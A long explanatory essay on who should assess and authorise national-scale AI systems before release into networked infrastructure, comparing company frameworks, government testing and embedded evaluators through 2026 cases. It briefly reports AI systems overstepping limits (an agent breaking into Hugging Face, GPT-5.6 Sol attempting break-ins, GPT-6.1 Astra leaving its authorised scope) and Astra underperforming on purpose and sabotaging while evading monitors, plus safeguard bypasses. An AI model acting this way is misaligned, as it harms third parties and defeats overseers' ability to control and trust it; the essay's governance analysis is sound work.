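# Who should assess and authorise a national-scale AI system before it is released into networked infrastructure

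## What is released, and what has to be decided

A national-scale AI system is one that a large part of a country's people or essential services depend on at the same time. Networked infrastructure is the connected computer systems that run electricity, water, payments, hospitals, telecommunications and government IT. Before a developer releases a national-scale system into that infrastructure, somebody has to find out what the system can do, and somebody has to decide whether to allow the release. The United States has no settled rule for who does either. This became a practical dispute in June 2026, when the government issued an order against a model that the San Francisco company Anthropic had put on general sale three days earlier, and Anthropic switched the model off for all customers worldwide.

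### Two kinds of system

One kind of national-scale system is a general model that people reach over the internet. The most capable general models at any given time, such as those in Anthropic's Claude series and OpenAI's GPT series, are called frontier models. A customer can ask such a model questions or run it as an agent, giving it tools and network access to carry out a task with little human direction. An agent opens websites, sends requests and runs code, and many of the computers it connects to belong to people who are not customers. Claude Fable 5, the model in the June dispute, had gone to "hundreds of millions of people", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The model was three days old at the time, so the figure probably counts everyone who had access, whether or not they had used it.

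The other kind is a model built into the running of an essential service. A grid company might use one to forecast demand, a bank to screen payments, and a hospital to sort referrals. The public deals with the organisation rather than directly with the model, and may not know that a model had any part in what happened to them.

A general model becomes part of infrastructure when an operator, meaning the utility, bank, hospital or agency that runs a service, buys access to it. Anthropic has announced that DXC Technology, a large IT services company, will integrate Claude into the systems that banks and airlines rely on, and that Tata Consultancy Services will build products on Claude for clients in financial services, healthcare and the public sector. These announcements come from the seller and do not show how much any bank or hospital already depends on the model, but they do show that models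 reach infrastructure through contractors as well as operators.

Integration also changes what needs to be tested. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) describes AI systems as embedded among human operators, data pipelines and physical infrastructure, with a frequent gap between a model's behaviour in tests and its reliability in use. The developer can examine the model, but only the operator can examine it together with the equipment, databases and staff around it.

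### From training to withdrawal

Anthropic's two Mythos models together went through most of the stages of release within about five months of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the early stages, and its successor illustrates the later ones. Anthropic released the successor in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview mentions these "snapshots" and a "helpful only" version with no safeguards, which the company keeps for testing. At this stage few people outside the developer are at risk, as long as the model cannot reach outside networks and nobody steals its parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer can still undo nearly everything by stopping the run or deleting a snapshot, but nobody can recall the parameters once they are stolen.

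The next stage is internal deployment, when the company that built the model starts using it. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before opening it to wide use by staff on 24 February. The review was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. Any harm would fall there first, and the company could repair much of it because it controls the machines and can cut the model off. It loses that control once an agent gets out onto someone else's network.

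In a limited preview, a small chosen group gets access before the public. Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April it gave the model to partner organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limited them to cybersecurity work, and decided not to release it generally. If a partner's finding leaks or the partner misuses it, the people at risk include everyone who runs the affected software. A developer can revoke a few partners' access in minutes, but the partners will still know about any flaws they have found.

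The developer does not always decide alone who gets access. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group at the US government's request. Officials were to approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to a memo by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Altman accepted the testing, but TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* quotes him as disliking "the idea of the government picking the customers."

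General release makes a model available to the public or to any paying customer. On 9 June Anthropic released its new model in two configurations. It describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with additional safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 as the version for a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. After general release, the users include people with bad intentions, who can harm others by attacking their computers. The company can still close access, because the model runs on servers that it or its cloud partners control, but users keep whatever the model has already produced for them. The developer of an open-weight model cannot close access, because it has published the model's parameters and anyone can run it.

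After release, operators integrate the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, advising companies after the June order, pointed to internal tools, autonomous agents and systems that automatically route prompts, code or other data to a model. This exposes patients, passengers and account holders, who did not choose the model and cannot opt out of it. An operator's ability to go back depends on whether it has kept the old software, a second supplier or staff who still know how to do the job by hand.

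Fable 5 had only just reached that stage when Anthropic withdrew it. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that weaker models on public sale could find the same vulnerabilities.

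Access returned in steps. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's announcement that Mythos 5 could return to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers"; Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put that group at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Withdrawal was therefore reversible, but it also causes harm, because an operator loses a working component at a time it did not choose. The damage in June was probably modest, since customers had had only three days to build on Fable 5 and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The same order a year after release would have disrupted systems that had come to depend on the model.

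Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 on 1 July with a newly trained classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging, and when it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. An operator who had tested Fable 5 on 10 June would have found, three weeks later, that some of the same requests went to a different model. Only the developer can reverse such an update, because the model does not run on the operator's machines.

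### Assessment, authorisation and oversight

These stages involve three separate jobs. Assessment is gathering and judging evidence about what a system can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold. Authorisation is the decision, by someone entitled to make it, that the system may be released or put to a given use. Oversight is monitoring the system after authorisation, with the power to restrict or withdraw it. An assessor may set out the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Many disputes about "testing" are really about authorisation, because many people who would accept more evidence object to someone else having a veto.

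The US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models shows how far assessment can be separated from authorisation. The centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became CAISSI. In May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate companies' models before public release and again after deployment, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre seems to have tested the Mythos-class model days before it went offline. But the decision to block the model came out of a contest among people with influence over the president, and the centre's findings apparently had little effect on it. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to heed the centre. Assessment and authorisation were disconnected even though the department that houses the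 centre also formally issued the order.

An assessor without power also has trouble getting its findings to the public. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". That may well be right, but the public learned it from the company whose safeguards were tested. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The article contrasts the centre with the US car-safety agency, which crash-tests cars, shares the data and then sets national standards.

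Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has more money and staff than its American counterpart. Like that counterpart, it has no direct regulatory powers, as Transformer notes, so its access to models depends on the companies' consent. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

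An authority can also use its power without publishing its evidence. Anthropic complained that the letter of 12 June gave no specifics of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in complaining, but a customer who lost the model that evening had no document from which to judge whether the order was sound.

Companies do all three jobs for their own models unless someone else takes one over. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards required before the company proceeds. Anthropic's is its Responsible Scaling Policy, but Anthropic states in a footnote to the Mythos Preview card that its decision to withhold the model from general release did not stem from that policy. The company's most consequential release decision of the spring was therefore discretionary,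 even though the rules were in place. Agreements among companies do not fill the gap. The accord that technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for external assessment and board oversight, but Vellante (2026) points out in *The AI control gap* that it creates no public authority with mandatory access or penalties, so it does not settle what happens when an assessor finds a problem.

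### What scale and connection change

Companies release ordinary software without anyone's permission, even though it has faults too. National-scale AI systems differ partly because they expose so many more people at once. Suppose a model does something harmful in one session out of a million. A tester who runs 10,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the public uses the model for 100 million sessions a day from the day of release, the harm will happen about 100 times a day.

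A single fault can also make many operators' systems fail together because they share a component. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Hospitals usually fail one at a time, and their neighbours take the ambulances. If they all rely on the same model, a bad update or a sudden withdrawal hits them all in the same hour, and no neighbour can help. Even if each hospital had assessed the model carefully and approved it for good reasons, none would have been in a position to see this risk to the country.

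In November 2026, a Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to US flights, disruptions at major banks and the loss of an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) all occurred within six days, according to the dates security writer Nicole Perlroth lists in NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week*. The explanations collected in Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) do not establish the common cause that many people suspected. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade and JPMorgan Chase a software bug. The Federal Aviation Administration traced its trouble to a flood of data from routers in two states but did not find the underlying cause. Officials publicly tied only the NSA failure to AI, and only indirectly, because the agency was patching a flaw that people had found with heavy help from AI.

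That indirect link means a model can disrupt an operator that never bought it. Experts in CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026) think hurried patching was likely a major factor in the outages, though they acknowledge that the causes remain unclear. Microsoft alone dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times the number a year before. One security executive said emergency patches were going into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing.

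Agents reach third parties more directly. In the summer of 2026, a system running on OpenAI's models broke into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the system's hacking abilities. According to Tech Policy Press, Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Hugging Face had not bought the system or agreed to the test. A contract between a developer and a customer can divide risk between them, but it gives no say to the owners of other computers the system might reach.

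A single decision is not enough for a system that is updated after release. An approval applies to the system that the assessor examined, and the Fable 5 that returned in July differed slightly from the one that Anthropic had launched in June. Requiring fresh approval for every change would delay urgent repairs, but if no change required it, the approval would soon describe a version that nobody is running. Any authorisation scheme therefore has to specify which changes need new approval. The US government has already singled out some models for attention. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, sets up voluntary early testing for "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the NSA sets.

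### Six answers to "who decides"

- The company that built the system decides, since its staff know the model best and can change it fastest.
- Independent evaluators and an industry standards body assess it, some of them as embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with continuing access to its models and staff.
- Government agencies test it by agreement with the company, bringing classified knowledge of threats and leaving the decision to release where it was.
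- A public authority must approve the system or can block it, under a statute that sets out the grounds and the procedure.
- Infrastructure operators and their regulators decide at the point of use, because a model that is safe for drafting letters may be unsafe for controlling a water supply.
- Nobody approves it before release, and the law deals with harm when harm occurs.

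## The company that built the system decides

In the United States the developer usually decides when to release a frontier model, although the government intervened over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Supporters of this arrangement argue that the developer knows the model best, already holds the evidence, can act within hours and suffers the consequences of its own mistakes.

### What the developer knows and can do

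The argument that the company knows its system best depends on its access to the system. A publicly available model refuses many dangerous requests, so anyone who tests only that version learns how well the refusals work but little about what the model could do without them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff test a version that almost never refuses, at its most powerful settings and with the best available software tools. They treat the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

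GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows what such access yields. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so they built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Outside testers could run the same test if OpenAI let them. They would find it harder to repeat the simulation described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which was based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in that simulation.

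The developer can also retrain the model to fix weaknesses that an outside assessor could only report. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse prohibited hacking requests more reliably, then tested it with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Another argument for letting the company decide is speed. OpenAI's staff evaluated Astra over a few days in early August and concluded on the evening of 6 August that they could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) came out the next day. The company also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A public authority would have needed people inside the company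 to stop work that fast. Stopping early matters because the danger can begin before release, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests. A regulator who examined only finished models would have been too late to prevent the break-in, but OpenAI didn't prevent it either, even though it had all the access and authority it needed.

The claim that the company bears the consequences of its mistakes is the weakest of the four. The developer loses sales if it delays, and it has legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to meet Californian and European law, names the subsidiaries responsible for compliance in each place. The severe harms OpenAI must assess under it include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A company might pay for part of such a disaster, but patients, passengers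 and the owners of other computers would bear much of the rest, while the company would keep the revenue from releasing early. It therefore has reason to accept more risk than they would.

### OpenAI's procedure

The procedure below comes from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

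OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and the "Critical" level if it could open a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

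OpenAI reviews every frontier model it plans to release, and agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only staff use them. It also reviews an existing model if the conditions of use change significantly, for example when the company adds a major new feature. Staff run automated tests with pass marks set in advance and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group within the company, receives the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study, such as trials by outside experts.

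If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It sets out the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, how well they work and what risk remains. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the protections insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release.

The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which, in the framework's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, so an adviser who often objects may not be reappointed, although nothing in the published rules suggests that this has happened.

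The board sits above the chief executive and has a Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI made this an independent oversight committee, it named Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, but the framework does not require the board's approval before a release, so a reversal may come only after the model is in public use.

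The procedure also leaves out common-cause failure. OpenAI designed it to address severe harms such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and it does not require anyone to check how many operators rely on the same model.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic organises its decisions around periodic reports rather than a separate approval for each model. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly deployed models and some that only its staff use. It sets out the evidence on each risk, the protections in place and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

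Anthropic's specialists draft the Risk Report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release may go ahead. After approving the report, they share it and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic set up the Trust so that its trustees would have no financial interest in the company, and gave it the right to elect part of the board.

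According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 of the policy, dated 29 April, entitled the Trust to regular briefings, let it request an outside review of a Risk Report and gave it approval over the choice of reviewers. A Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the Trust only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because rival models have already created most of it. The trustees are told of decisions on ordinary releases but don't make them. The policy contains no express power to reverse decisions like the one at OpenAI, though a board can always overrule or dismiss a chief executive.

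Anthropic also lets its staff check its work. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. Staff can report breaches anonymously and can take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. About once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required staff to prepare a safety case when a model reached a "critical capability level". General release had to wait until a corporate governance body found the safety case adequate. The decision therefore stayed within the company, but it rested with a committee rather than a named executive.

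### Four decisions to hold back

In 2026, three companies restricted, delayed or shelved four models. Anthropic withheld one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release in April because of its hacking ability. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this, because it has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for hacking. Earlier that month, Anthropic had clarified that it could pause whenever it saw fit, even where the policy did not require it. Since no rule required Anthropic to withhold the model, it can decline to do the same next time.

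OpenAI followed its framework in deciding whether to release Astra. After the warning of 7 August, it slowed the model's development, halting certain training runs for two weeks and holding back the largest until 28 August. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not proceed until their work met the new requirements: "As long as it takes". On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, with plans to give more defenders access later.

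OpenAI released the rest of the model broadly on 3 September. Its account of the decision does not name an individual. The framework assigned the decision to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he had designated.

The published evidence for that decision is mixed. OpenAI ran tests that tempted each model to break into surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The jailbreak figure means that about one prohibited request in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, though separate classifiers back up those refusals, so an attacker would not necessarily have succeeded that often. OpenAI also reported a regression in monitoring, a further safeguard. When testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI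 replied that these results came mostly from tests in which staff had told the model to evade, and that Astra otherwise broke restrictions less often than its predecessor. A careful person could have decided either way on this evidence, and the decision was made by someone who worked for a company that stood to profit from the release.

Later in September OpenAI shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Meta also delayed a model in its Muse series. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, attributed the delay to safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned the delay in mid-September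 while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

These cases are evidence that companies do not always yield to commercial pressure. Each company gave up or postponed revenue, and no public authority is known to have ordered any of the four decisions. But the sample is skewed, because companies have good reason to announce their restraint. If an advisory group opposed a release and the chief executive went ahead, the public might never hear of it. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it offers a summary of the advisory group's recommendation only to employees who ask for one.

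### Rules that the company can change

The main objection to company control is that the company writes the rules, applies them and can relax them. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends and leadership decides, both on releases and on proposed changes to the framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Outsiders can read the new version but have no vote on it.

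Some changes affect what a company counts as a danger. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that society had to deal with much of the problem by other means. A year later OpenAI listed "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and relies mainly on monitoring after release, so the law seems to have put manipulation back on OpenAI's list without yet producing a firm test before release.

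Other changes have concerned timing. OpenAI stated in the same April 2025 framework that it expected to update its rules before any model reached the Critical level. In mid-August 2026, more than a week after concluding that Astra might have reached that level, it was still rewriting them. Anthropic had a smaller lapse in its first year, when it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself and gave a sensible reason for the extension, that the shorter interval forced staff to rush testing, but it was still relaxing a deadline it had missed.

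The most important change is Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with a new version. From 2023 the company had committed not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. The pledge was looser in practice than it sounded, because the May 2025 version of the policy let Anthropic judge what risk was acceptable. If a model needed stronger protections than the company could yet supply, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Still, the pledge gave outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

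Anthropic has now split its old commitments into what it plans to do regardless of competitors and what it recommends the whole industry do to keep catastrophic risk low. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It describes the targets in its published Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic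 concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies.

Anthropic sets a high threshold for "highly capable" AI. Either a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress has doubled and research automation could plausibly explain it. A model could be dangerous to a power grid long before that. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February. In July it specified that AI tools dramatically speeding up research would not meet the threshold if overall progress stayed constant or slowed. It explained that it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this hard to define. That is plausible, but the July wording also makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic decides when its own models have reached it.

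Two weeks before the February rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had reached one of its existing thresholds, the one for AI research, and that doing so needed more subjective judgement than it liked. A critic can conclude from the timing that the company removed a limit as it approached that limit. Anthropic could answer that a halt to development should not depend on a limit that nobody can measure. Both may be true. Either way, the pledge lasted only as long as the company wanted to keep it, so an operator or a government could not have based plans on it.

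### Acting alone while rivals proceed

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's restraint works only if the others show restraint too. It argues that if one developer paused while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier, which might increase the total danger. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

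OpenAI has a similar provision with tighter limits. If it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area. It must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Those safeguards could still be very weak if the rival's are, but the duty to announce gives outsiders a chance to object.

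The strength of the reply depends on what a pause would achieve. If any of several companies could create the same danger, such as a model that helps to make weapons, one company's pause may only shift customers to another. The reply is much less persuasive when the harm comes from a company's own model. If OpenAI's agents are breaking into other people's networks, stopping those agents prevents those break-ins even if every rival carries on. OpenAI's two-week pause in August suggests that a leading developer can sustain a short halt, though it is little evidence of whether one could sustain a halt of a year. An operator choosing a model for a hospital also gains nothing from knowing that a competitor's model is worse.

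Anthropic's reply also raises a problem for company control. If competition prevents a developer from holding back a model when it believes it should, the developer's better knowledge of the model does not lead to a better decision. Requiring the board and the Trust to approve any case built on marginal risk offers some protection. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, finds another benefit in the Risk Reports, which let Anthropic signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even while it proceeds. Such a warning would be useful to a government that could act on it, but the company would still be releasing the model.

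Anthropic writes in the policy that, in the long run, third parties rather than the developers themselves should probably decide which of the relevant frontier developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough. Until governments set that up, it suggests that auditors and standards bodies could review the arguments by voluntary agreement.

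## Independent evaluators and an industry standards body assess it

Rival executives and many outside researchers support Anthropic's suggestion that auditors and standards bodies review developers' safety arguments. The main argument for it is that an assessor who neither built the model nor profits from its release has less reason than the developer's staff to interpret the evidence favourably when it is mixed, as it was for GPT-6 Astra.

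Outside evaluators also bring specialist knowledge and think of new ways to probe a model, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine that material in confidence and publish their conclusions. They could also report a chief executive's decision to overrule the company's own safety advisers.

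Most advocates of outside assessment would still let the company decide whether to release the system. The assessment's value then depends on what the assessor can see, who pays for it, what the assessor may publish and whether anyone has to act on the findings.

### Four kinds of assessor

A contracted evaluator tests a model by agreement with the developer, usually shortly before release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with GPT-6 Astra, but it got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said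 the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

Contracted evaluators also differ in what they publish. Some put full reports on their own websites. In other cases, the only public record is a short mention in the developer's system card, with little detail on how the evaluator reached the result. AEF-1 includes a list of questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest, and outsiders know about the four days because SecureBio answered them.

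Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators who observe models during training, follow release decisions and talk directly to employees. This access addresses the shortage of time for evaluation and lets evaluators examine the company's conduct as well as its finished models.

A statutory auditor performs an audit required by law, as accountants do for a listed company's books. The developer usually pays for the audit but cannot skip it. An industry body sets the same tests for all its members, so a hospital or grid company choosing between two models can compare their results.

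| Assessor | Access | Payment | Publication | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted evaluator | The model, often for days or weeks | The developer or the evaluator's own donors | Depends on the contract | None |
| Embedded evaluator | Close to an employee's, and continuing | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR uses its own funds | METR can publish without Anthropic's approval | None |
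| Statutory auditor | Whatever the law obliges the developer to show | Usually the developer | Depends on the law | None, unless a regulator acts on the audit |
| Industry body | Whatever members agree to or the law requires | Usually members' fees | Depends on the body's rules | Only if passing its tests is a condition of release |

The last column explains much of the doubt about outside assessment. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), argues that outside testers can find flaws but cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. She would add measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix deficiencies and clearly assigned responsibilities. For a national-scale system, those outsiders would include hospital and power grid operators, who may now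 learn of a failed check only if somebody chooses to publish it.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether training produces models that behave as intended. Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, and he called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to do so. When OpenAI halted some training runs in August, for instance, outsiders mostly had to take its word for it. Amodei committed Anthropic to the step immediately and called on governments to require it of other companies.

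Six days later Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test models and safeguards and carry out red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. The arrangement is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic expects each frontier company to eventually have several evaluators at once.

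On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving similar access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

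Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. Anthropic withholds customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and details of model architecture, which it fears could leak because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share architecture details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

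METR can publish its views on risk levels, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content. These terms are a real improvement on a contract that lets the developer choose which results to mention. But six people can follow only part of what happens at a company of Anthropic's size.

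Amodei and Anthropic compare the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only persuade Anthropic or publish.

OpenAI's commitments are more general. Sam Altman said the company would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI also backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators, as Rubio-Licht reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) likewise listed embedded evaluators among five elements he thinks a federal law should contain. A legal duty would matter because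 a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also remove them.

### Conflicts of interest

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard because Anthropic pays it directly for the evaluation. NPR found that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. An Accenture evaluator who found a serious problem might delay a product that colleagues were helping to sell. Neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict. When NPR asked about it, Accenture referred to the press releases and Anthropic did not respond.

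On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they wrote that frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have "other significant commercial business" with it, and that an evaluator should not accept any payment that depends on its findings. Nothing published suggests that Accenture's fee depends on its findings, but Accenture's other work for Anthropic looks hard to reconcile with the rule on commercial business. Anthropic justified paying Accenture directly by citing the "importance and urgency" of the work and said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

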